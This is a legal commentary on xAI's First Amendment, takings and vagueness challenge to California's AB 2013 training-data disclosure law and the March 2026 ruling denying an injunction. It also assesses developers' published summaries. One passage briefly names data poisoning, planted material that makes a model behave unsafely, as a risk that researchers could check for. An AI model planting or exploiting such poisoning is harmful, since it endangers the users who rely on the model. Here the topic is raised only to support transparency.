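# The March 2026 ruling in xAI v. Bonta: legal commentary and consequences for AI transparency laws

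## The California law, the lawsuit and the legal tests

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is suing Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. (xAI has since merged with SpaceX, and some documents call it SpaceXAI.) On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard arguments on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

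Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires AI developers to do little more than publish a web page about their training data. Lawyers have followed the case because xAI's arguments could affect other laws. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest on its face but warns that xAI's free-speech theory, if courts accepted it, would cast doubt on many other AI transparency rules and on ordinary disclosure duties in finance, health and environmental law.

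### What training data is and why companies guard it

A training dataset is a collection of information (text, images, audio, tables of figures) from which an AI model learns patterns. Developers buy datasets ready-made, license them, pull them from other companies' software or build them from scratch. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates and incomplete entries, and convert it into tokens, numbers that stand for words, characters or phrases. The model first trains on a huge number of tokens, getting better at predicting which one comes next. Engineers later fine-tune it on a smaller, better dataset, much of it labelled or picked by hand, to make its answers more reliable.

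This description comes from xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and is uncontroversial as an account of how the industry works. The argument xAI builds on it is more open to dispute. The company argues that three kinds of facts about its datasets are worth money only while they stay secret: where the data came from, how much of it there is, and how xAI cleaned and refined it. It uses legal data as an example. Many developers might train on the websites of federal and state courts. A developer that also thought of a less obvious source, or assembled a private collection of briefs on common legal questions, would have a better legal model, and a rival that learned of the source would get the same material. xAI also argues that competitors could learn what they lack from the size of a dataset, and which data xAI believes is most useful from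 its cleaning methods.

The legal example is hypothetical and comes from a party to the case, but people on the other side of the argument have granted part of the point. *Scouting the battlefield* (Haas, 2025) cites the bill's records to show that California's legislators had recognised that a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary, and that too much detail could let competitors work out which data a model used. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compared the selection and treatment of training data to a "secret recipe".

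Secrecy can also protect developers from legal claims, because a list of sources could help people confirm a suspicion that a company trained on their copyrighted work or personal details. Haas considered exposing such use one of the legislature's aims, and he expected fuller disclosure to increase developers' legal risks as well as weaken their competitive position.

### What AB 2013 requires

The bill's author was Jacqui Irwin, a member of the California Assembly. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, she wanted consumers to be able to decide whether they trust an AI system, compare it with others and guard against its shortcomings. The law doesn't state these goals or any other purpose. Its text is short, consisting of sections 3110 and 3111 of the Civil Code.

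Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), a developer is any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use. A substantial modification is any new version or update that materially changes the system's functions or performance, expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to customers is therefore probably a developer too, as both Haas and Goodwin concluded.

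The law covers only generative systems, meaning those that produce text, images, video, audio or similar content. It applies whether or not users pay. A company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff do not count as "members of the public", so the law does not cover some in-house systems. Haas thought a firm that obtains a system purely for its own finance or personnel work would also be exempt. He was less sure about an insurer that uses a model to summarise claim files and relies on the summaries to decide claims. The insurer's customers do not use the model, but its summaries affect their claims.

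The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers any system released on or after 1 January 2022, which includes all of xAI's models. By its own account, xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023 and released Grok-1 that November, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. It released the first two before the governor signed the bill, and began work on the first before Irwin introduced the bill on 31 January 2024, according to the date in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. A developer must post documentation before each new system, or each substantial modification of an old one, becomes available to Californians.

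That documentation has to include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve topics. In plain words they are:

1. where the datasets came from, or who owns them;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
3. how many data points they contain (general ranges will do, with estimates for datasets that keep changing);
4. what types of data points these are, meaning the types of labels if the data has labels and its general characteristics if it has none;
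5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which is data about groups of consumers without their identities;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed the data, and for what purpose;
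10. the period of collection, and whether collection is still going on;
11. when the datasets first came into use in the system's development;
12. whether the development used synthetic data, which is artificial data generated from a seed of other data.

The law exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity. Because the first two exemptions require a sole purpose, a general chatbot that some customers use for security work is not exempt.

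Developers must publish documentation about their training data, but nothing on the list requires them to publish the data itself, source code, or a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and in effect the model. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary may give her a source and a range of dates to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

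The hardest question in the text is how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, because the legislature did not define the phrase. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", and Haas found that legislators replaced this with something lighter. Half of the twelve topics begin with "whether", so a developer could arguably answer most of those with a yes or no. But the twelve topics are a minimum, since the summary is "not limited to" them, and xAI complains that it cannot tell whether the state expects 100 words or 100 pages. It is also unclear which datasets the summary must cover. The duty concerns data used to "train" a system, which the law defines to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, but the summary must cover datasets used in the system's "development", which could include material that the developer gathered, tried and dropped.

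Haas, writing a year before the law took effect, expected courts to settle such doubts in favour of more disclosure, since the legislative record leans that way. But the first summaries, which OpenAI and Anthropic posted around the start of 2026, were general. The level of detail required affects the constitutional case as well as compliance. If a general summary is enough, xAI has few secrets to lose. A requirement for real detail would strengthen xAI's complaint about its secrets, but also California's claim that consumers learn something useful. xAI therefore has a reason to argue that the law requires a lot, and California that it requires little, the reverse of what a company and a state would usually want.

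### The lawsuit, from the complaint to the order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024. xAI waited fifteen months and sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar the attorney general permanently from enforcing it, as Goodwin (2026) set out in an alert on the complaint. xAI made three claims:

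- The law takes its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, because publishing a trade secret (information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret) destroys it.
- The law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment, because it forces the company to publish statements it would rather not make.
- The law is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because a developer cannot tell from terms such as "dataset" and "high-level summary" what it has to publish.

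A day after suing, xAI posted a short disclosure on its website. It called this a precaution and said the disclosure revealed no trade secrets, but that California might well find it insufficient. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much more the state can require xAI to disclose.

On 16 January 2026 xAI moved for a preliminary injunction, an order that would temporarily block the law. California filed its opposition on 2 February. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) summarised the state's position that AB 2013 requires companies to disclose only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, and gives them enough guidance to comply. xAI replied on 9 February, and Judge Bernal heard argument on 23 February. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, he then asked the state for a further filing, which it submitted on 27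 February, and xAI responded on 2 March. He denied the injunction on 4 March.

Some accounts give the wrong date for the order or the wrong court. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the order to Thursday 5 March, as does the law firm Jones Walker. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) has a time stamp from late on 4 March, so the earlier date is right. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that xAI sued in the Northern District of California, but the caption on xAI's own motion lists the Central District.

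### What a preliminary injunction requires

Lawsuits over a law's validity can take years, and a preliminary injunction protects the challenger in the meantime. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter*, the injunction is an "extraordinary remedy" that requires a "clear showing" that the plaintiff is entitled to it. The federal trial court quoted this language in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a dispute over California's climate reporting laws.

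xAI's motion lists what a challenger has to show. It must be likely to win the case in the end. It must face irreparable injury, the kind that a later victory could not repair. That injury must outweigh the harm that an injunction would do to the state, and the injunction must be in the public interest.

In a constitutional case, the likelihood of success matters most. Courts generally treat the loss of a constitutional right as an irreparable injury, so a company that can show it will probably win on free speech has also mostly shown injury. xAI evidently took this view, since it spent about fourteen pages of its motion on the likelihood of success and less than two on everything else. Judge Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims, which was enough to deny the motion.

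Judge Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but this did not decide the case, and Jones Walker rightly noted that the court was not blessing the law's constitutionality. His order on the speech claim rests more on thin evidence than on a view that the law is plainly valid. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, and that the information before him was insufficient for more. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* show that he left specific questions open. For instance, xAI might still prove that dataset summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than transparency needs. He also allowed that later evidence could change the result on vagueness.

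An appeals court can also reverse a refusal to grant an injunction at this stage. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges reversed a trial court's refusal to block another California law, which required social media companies to report on their terms of service and content moderation. The plaintiff was X, the social network that Musk also owns.

The same caution applies when the challenger wins. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit found parts of the two climate laws likely unconstitutional. WilmerHale, in *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), and Morrison Foerster, in *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), told clients that the merits remain undecided and that each side can still prove its case in the trial court.

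### Three tests for compelled speech

xAI's chance of winning its speech claim depends heavily on how strictly a court examines the law. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak, and this protection covers facts as well as opinions. A law that orders a company to publish particular information dictates the content of its speech, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default.

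Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is advertising, speech that proposes a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has extended the category to some disclosures that inform people about an actual or potential transaction. If a required disclosure counts as commercial speech, a court reviews it under one of two less demanding tests, *Central Hudson* (1980) or *Zauderer* (1985), each named after a Supreme Court case about advertising.

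| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | How laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech, unless the speech is commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | They rarely survive |
| Central Hudson test (a form of intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Some survive, some fail |
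| Zauderer test | Commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial; some judges would confine it to correcting misleading advertising | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

The November climate ruling shows how much the choice of test matters, because the court applied two of the tests to different parts of one statute. SB 253 requires large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. From 2027 it would also have required them to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and others in their value chain. The majority treated the first duty as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the duty likely survived. It held that the second duty was not commercial speech, because it concerned other people's conduct too remote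 from the company's own business. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the second duty likely failed.

The judges examined the evidence closely when they applied intermediate scrutiny to the part that survived. They accepted studies finding that mandatory reporting of this kind had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. They rejected another of California's justifications, preventing misleading claims by companies, because the evidence in the record did not support it. Since the duty passed intermediate scrutiny, they did not have to decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test should have applied.

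Arguments under Zauderer tend to be about the word "uncontroversial". Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones carried in a pocket. Later decisions struck down warnings about cancer risk from the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Disagreement among experts can therefore be enough to take a disclosure out of the easiest test, even when the subject is not political.

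Judge Bernal chose the Central Hudson test for AB 2013 after finding that the summaries were likely commercial speech. That test was harder for California to meet than Zauderer, although PPC Land's account of the order reverses the two.

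## What companies disclosed in early 2026

AB 2013 had been in force for two months when Judge Bernal ruled, and several of xAI's largest competitors had already posted documents under it. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lawyers and researchers were discussing by January, are all general. In mid-January, Goodwin compared OpenAI's summary with Anthropic's and found that neither company had named any datasets.

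### The published summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. OpenAI lists public data, data from third parties, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. Its only disclosure about cleaning the data is that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. For more detail, it refers readers to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes about its models.

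Anthropic used a numbered list and explained each answer. It said that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler (a program that automatically visits and copies pages), that the data it collects "incidentally" includes personal information, and that it sometimes uses tools to obscure sensitive data. OpenAI did not explain how it collects public data.

Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and the chatbot Gemini. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google as writing that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright, trademark, or patent protection". Google also wrote that some of its datasets "include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information", while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote only that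 theirs "may" include aggregate consumer information.

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers on three of the twelve topics. Anthropic's wording comes from Goodwin and from Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a critical essay in the newsletter Model Republic. OpenAI's wording comes from its page as updated in the summer of 2026.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
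|---|---|---|
| Sources | "publicly available data", data from third parties, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, data from third parties "through commercial arrangements", data from users and labelling services, synthetic data |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights"; some public-domain content |

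It is less clear what xAI published. In its motion, xAI cited its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025, as its precautionary disclosure. xAI (2025) opens the framework by describing it as an account of how the company handles significant risks, including catastrophic ones, and stating that it complies with a different California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Johnston reproduced xAI's AB 2013 disclosure in his essay and found it about as vague as OpenAI's.

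### Do the summaries satisfy the law?

Johnston suspected that Anthropic had used its own chatbot, Claude, to write its summary. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified the document as entirely AI-written, and Johnston put the probability at about 99.99 percent. His evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because he derived the figure from Pangram's claimed error rate of one in 10,000. That rate measures how often the program flags human-written text, which is different from the chance that a flagged text was written by a human. He also noticed that the file's title still began with "DRAFT" and "ACP". ACP may well be lawyers' shorthand for attorney-client privilege, in which case a lawyer had at least handled the draft, though Johnston guessed that it was the name of a software protocol.

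Johnston's complaints about the content are more serious, because they compare Anthropic's answers with the text of the statute. The statute requires developers to give the number of data points, which can be in general ranges, and Anthropic answered "billions of tokens". Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Johnston estimates that Anthropic's answer is too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million. The lower factor is plausible if "billions" means one or two billion, but the higher one would imply a dataset of a quadrillion tokens, for which he offers no evidence. Still, a reader who took the answer literally would greatly underestimate the size of the datasets.

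Anthropic wrote that the collection period for its public data varies by model and referred readers to each model's system card. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model, and found no collection period. He also could not find the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets in either the disclosure or the card. Anthropic wrote that its datasets may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets. Johnston pointed out that anyone could have written that without looking at the data.

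He also listed things he would have expected the summary to include. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world", and the company destroyed the books as it scanned them. The summary mentions neither the scanning nor the pirated book collections that came to light in litigation. Johnston acknowledged that an outside firm might have done the scanning, which would make the books third-party data. He also wondered why the list of data types omits audio when Claude has a voice mode, though he accepted that separate speech software could explain it.

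Johnston is not hostile to the industry on copyright, and he dislikes parts of AB 2013. He thinks the law is specific about unimportant things, such as dates of first use, but does not address dangerous material. He considers Anthropic's summary possibly the best of those he read, so his criticism applies at least as much to the others.

The legislature required only a "high-level summary", and Johnston concedes that "we train on the internet and other data" is one. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) adds that without official guidance companies have every reason to disclose as little as possible, and predicts that the first summaries will become the de facto standard for other companies.

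This reply works better for some topics than for others. "Publicly available data" is a high-level description of a source, though an unhelpful one. But the statute also requires developers to disclose whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information. Even a high-level answer to that is yes or no, so "may include" doesn't answer it. Leaving out a date that the statute lists doesn't make a summary higher-level either.

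Anthropic has since disclosed some of the missing kinds of information for a later model, Claude Opus 5. The European Union's AI Act requires a separate training-data summary on an official form, and Anthropic's summary from August 2026 gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It also names kinds of sites Anthropic crawled, including technical documentation, open-source software and mathematics sites. It is hard to see why a comparable range of dates would have been a secret in January.

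On the day of Judge Bernal's ruling, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the training data summaries required in Europe. They did not assess the documents published under California's AB 2013. Four of the five European summaries they graded passed, including some from small open-source teams, which is some evidence that better summaries are feasible. However, developers who give their models away have less to lose from openness, so the comparison with OpenAI or xAI is limited.

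### What consumers can learn

xAI's answer is almost nothing. In its motion the company argues that consumers care how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to use technical details about datasets. It points to the test results it publishes for Grok, such as whether the model shows political bias and what it does when a user asks for a wrong answer. (Judge Bernal did not accept that no consumer could make use of dataset information.)

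*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) lists several uses for training-data disclosures. Sources and data types can point to a model's biases. Collection dates can show users that its knowledge is out of date. Researchers can look for signs that someone could have "poisoned" the data by planting material that makes a model behave unsafely. They can also look for signs that the data contained the questions later used to test the model, which would inflate its scores. Consumers do not need to do this work themselves if journalists and academics do it for them.

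These are good reasons to want information about training data, but the summaries published in early 2026 contain little of it. A user cannot tell where ChatGPT's knowledge ends from OpenAI's statement that it began collecting data in about 2018 and is still doing so. A researcher worried about poisoning needs to know which sites a developer copied.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summaries to an ingredient label. Whitmer and Rashkovich, lawyers at a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting AB 2013, cite as one example the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train an early image generator. But researchers found that material because they could inspect the dataset. AB 2013 does not give anyone that access, and a summary like OpenAI's would not have revealed the problem.

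Some of the information was not new, either. Before AB 2013 took effect, Anthropic had already described its web crawler, saying that it followed website owners' instructions and stayed off password-protected pages. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quoted that description as part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on openness. The report also noted that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not identify specific sources for Claude 4, and the AB 2013 summary did not identify them either.

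The documents' most practical content may be their advice about opting out. OpenAI tells users they can stop it from training on their content and ask it to remove some personal information from ChatGPT's answers.

Shen and colleagues at Stanford University argue that laws like AB 2013 have three faults that companies could not fix by drafting better disclosures. The first, which they call a "specification gap," is that the law requires information that cannot achieve its goals. AB 2013 requires descriptions of data rather than access to it. Descriptions can tell people that a developer uses personal information, but not whether a model was trained on a particular person's information. Finding that out requires what they call membership access, a way to submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. No law they examined requires this.

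The second fault is weak enforcement, since AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and provides for no audits. The attorney general would probably have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. Full disclosure could help a copyright owner sue the developer for far more. Johnston mentions a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic faced over its training data. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break AB 2013.

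Outsiders would struggle to detect a false summary of a model's training data, because the model's answers are unreliable evidence of what it was trained on. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it when a user asks, and research has found that models can also complete passages word for word without having trained on them.

The third fault, the "impact gap", is that even accurate information may change nothing. If every good model trains on most of the internet, a consumer who objects has no alternative. Companies can also adapt to a disclosure rule without improving. When American law began requiring food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting it was less risky than leaving it out. An AI developer can protect itself in a similar way by saying that its data "may include copyrighted material", which is true whatever the data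 contains.

Shen and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from other fields. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of food products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Home buyers face about 50 federal loan disclosure forms, which overwhelm them without curbing predatory lending. Shen and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood an AB 2013 summary or acted on one. Their analogies are good reason to doubt the law's benefits, especially since checking a training dataset is harder than measuring vitamins, but they don't prove that the summaries are useless.

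### What copyright owners can learn

A copyright owner learns even less than a consumer, because she wants to know whether specific works were used. An illustrator who reads OpenAI's summary learns only that its data "may be protected by copyright". That is nearly self-evident for any system trained on the public internet, where most recent text and images are under copyright. OpenAI does not admit to using any particular work, so the statement would do little to help her in a lawsuit.

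Litigation has been far more revealing. The public learned about Anthropic's pirated books from court proceedings. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in another California federal court, the judge let the plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's training data. An order in the same case keeps such data confidential, and xAI cites that order as proof that courts regard training data as commercially valuable. A plaintiff who can inspect the data has little need for a public summary. Summaries could be more useful before a suit, when a copyright owner is deciding whether she has a case, but only if they name the sources of the data.

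### Why the summaries matter in court

The vagueness of these disclosures disappoints consumers and copyright owners but helps California defend the law. xAI's property claim depends on its being unable to comply without revealing trade secrets, and its rivals appear to have complied without revealing any. Sokhansanj argued in January that if the attorney general treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as sufficient, xAI would probably have to show that its own summary would be materially different and would cause it harm that theirs did not cause them.

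Hattingh thinks it would be "highly unusual" for xAI's disclosure to contain a trade secret if xAI wrote as generally as OpenAI and Anthropic did. For example, if xAI had invented a better rule for filtering data, it could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. It could also keep secret a method for dividing data between the early and late stages of training, since AB 2013 does not require developers to describe the division.

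xAI's later conduct makes its position harder still. It told the court that the size of its datasets was a secret. But in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it prepared in July for the European Union, it reported training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also disclosed that it licenses some text and images commercially, and that it ran its crawler from January 2024 to June 2026. The sources include "social media posts", which became "X social media posts" in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6* (2026). None of this was available to Judge Bernal in March. The size figures are only minimums, the highest bands on the form, and xAI can fairly say that they tell a competitor little. AB 2013 also accepts general ranges, though, so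 California can say the same about what it requires.

xAI's best response is that its rivals' summaries may not comply. California would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI over its own short disclosure, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). As long as the attorney general leaves that open, xAI can argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have merely not been challenged yet. Johnston wants companies to obey AB 2013, but his list of the statutory answers missing from Anthropic's summary is the sort of evidence that xAI could use to argue that the law demands much more than its rivals have published.

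## The March ruling on free speech

xAI asked Judge Bernal to treat AB 2013 as a law that dictates what a company says, and therefore to apply strict scrutiny. He agreed that strict scrutiny was the starting point, but found that the summaries were probably commercial speech. He then chose the Central Hudson test and decided that he did not have enough evidence to say xAI would probably win under it. His choice of Central Hudson over the easier Zauderer test is the part hardest to square with earlier decisions of the Ninth Circuit, which bind him.

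### Why the judge started from strict scrutiny

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) spends only about three pages on free speech. To argue for strict scrutiny, xAI relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Riley* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached charities. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion, pass on a state-drafted notice about free or low-cost abortions. In both cases the state wanted people to hear something factual, and the speakers still won.

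Judge Bernal accepted this starting point. According to PPC Land, he classed AB 2013 as a "direct disclosure requirement", meaning a law that makes a company inform the public itself. He took the category from the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law on drug prices. That law requires manufacturers to report to a state agency when a drug costs $100 or more for a month's supply and its price has risen by at least 10 percent in a year. The agency publishes most of what it receives. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, challenged the law as compelled speech and lost two to one.

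The majority in *Stolfi* distinguished between informing the public directly and reporting to the government. It considered it "fairly well-settled" that strict scrutiny applies to direct disclosure unless the speech is commercial. It was less sure about reports to the government. The law requires tax returns, chemical safety reports and companies' filings on executive pay, and the majority did not think each of these requirements should have to survive strict scrutiny or qualify as commercial speech. It would have preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for reporting requirements that force someone to make a political or ideological statement, but it left the question open because Oregon's law survived either way.

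California might therefore have been better off requiring developers to send their summaries to an agency for publication. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court similarly said that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial forms itself. Because AB 2013 makes developers post the summaries on their own websites, California cannot easily use this argument. That may not matter much, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two other California laws that required reports to the state.

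xAI also argued that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, which courts treat as an especially bad form of content regulation. Part of this argument concerned the exemptions for security, aircraft and national defence systems. xAI claimed that California was using a system's purpose as a proxy for the ideas it favours. This is a weak argument. A developer of an aircraft system gets the exemption whatever it believes, and a developer of a creative-writing system must publish a summary whatever it believes.

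### Whether the summaries are commercial speech

Courts often begin by asking whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These questions come from *Bolger* (1983), a Supreme Court case about mailed advertisements for contraceptives. A training-data summary refers to a product, but it is not an advertisement, and xAI would publish it only because the law requires it.

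These questions are guideposts. A disclosure can fail some of them and still fall within the category, because the Ninth Circuit extends it to some disclosures about transactions. For example, San Francisco required landlords to give tenants the contact details of tenants' rights organisations before negotiating a buyout. The phone-radiation case, *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), is another example. Neither disclosure proposed a sale, and the businesses might well have preferred not to make it.

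Judge Bernal put AB 2013 in the same group. In the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasoned that the summaries help people decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, rather than choose another. He saw nothing political in, for example, a consumer wanting to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data so that she can judge whether the model is reliable enough for her purposes.

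This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the 2024 decision about social media companies' reports on content moderation. The trial judge in that case had also relied on the audience, reasoning that potential users would see the reports and that this might affect their decision to join a platform. The Ninth Circuit rejected this as a test for commercial speech. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the panel agreed with X that such a rule would make almost any compelled disclosure by a business commercial speech, "no matter how political in nature". If Judge Bernal had relied only on the usefulness of the summaries to potential users, *X Corp.* would be a strong reason to reverse him.

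The better ground for distinguishing *X Corp.* is what the companies had to write. They had to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The panel thought this forced them to reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold). It held that the reports were non-commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. But it accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. A law could therefore require a company to publish its rules without requiring it to give its opinions on the subjects they cover.

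The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by a trade association for internet companies. California had required online businesses to report on the risks their data practices posed to children. The judges objected that the law would make businesses give opinions about which material was harmful and in effect recruit them as censors. They applied strict scrutiny here too.

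In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit attributed both results to the subjective and political nature of what companies were required to say. That explanation helps California a great deal, because a developer can state whether a dataset contains personal information, or when the data was collected, without giving an opinion, even if the answer is embarrassing. The majority also held that the political controversy over drug prices did not turn facts about them into non-commercial speech.

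Two parts of AB 2013 come closer to asking for an opinion. A developer has to describe how its datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned or changed them. Oregon's law raised a similar problem because it required manufacturers to report the factors behind a price increase. PhRMA said this demanded opinions, but the majority answered that what a company considered when it set a price is a historical fact. Oregon's lawyer had also told the judges that a bare list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. If California accepts equally short answers, a developer could write that it removed duplicates to make its model more reliable, which is hardly a political position.

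*Stolfi* is still not a perfect match for AB 2013. The majority relied on the fact that Oregon's reports contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, such as prices, costs and sales. Training-data summaries are also about a product, but few of the twelve topics are economic. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California on appeal, quotes the phrase in full, then replaces "economic" with an ellipsis on the next page when applying the phrase to AB 2013. The omission is understandable, since the nonprofit compares the summaries to ingredient lists, but "economic" is the word that fits AB 2013 poorly.

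A person who uses a chatbot for free is not buying anything in the usual sense, but the Ninth Circuit has applied commercial speech reasoning even where no sale was offered. In 2003 it borrowed that reasoning for a federal rule that made storm sewer operators teach the public how to dispose of toxic waste. Facts about training data also resemble product facts such as ingredients and country of origin. Judge Bernal was probably right to call the summaries commercial speech, but the reason is that they describe a product and do not require political opinions, not merely that users might find them relevant.

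His conclusion could become less secure if *Stolfi* were reversed. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on the speech claim, thought that the parts of Oregon's law dealing with pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. According to the majority, he would have limited commercial speech to information that people would disclose anyway when proposing a transaction. That test could help xAI, which says it works hard to keep facts about its datasets secret. PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court for review in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), which the Court docketed on 24 February, the day after Judge Bernal's hearing. xAI supported the petition in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

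### The claim that the law targets bias

xAI had another reason why the judge should apply strict scrutiny. It argued that California wanted to expose datasets it considered biased and so put pressure on developers to change what their models say. The company quoted a legislative analysis that referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". It also cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance.

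Judge Bernal found that the quotation came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from a legislator. The analysis had recorded the federation's arguments. He added that nothing in the statute suggested an attempt to influence the output of xAI's models. If some people avoided a model because they thought its training data was politically biased, he considered that their right as consumers.

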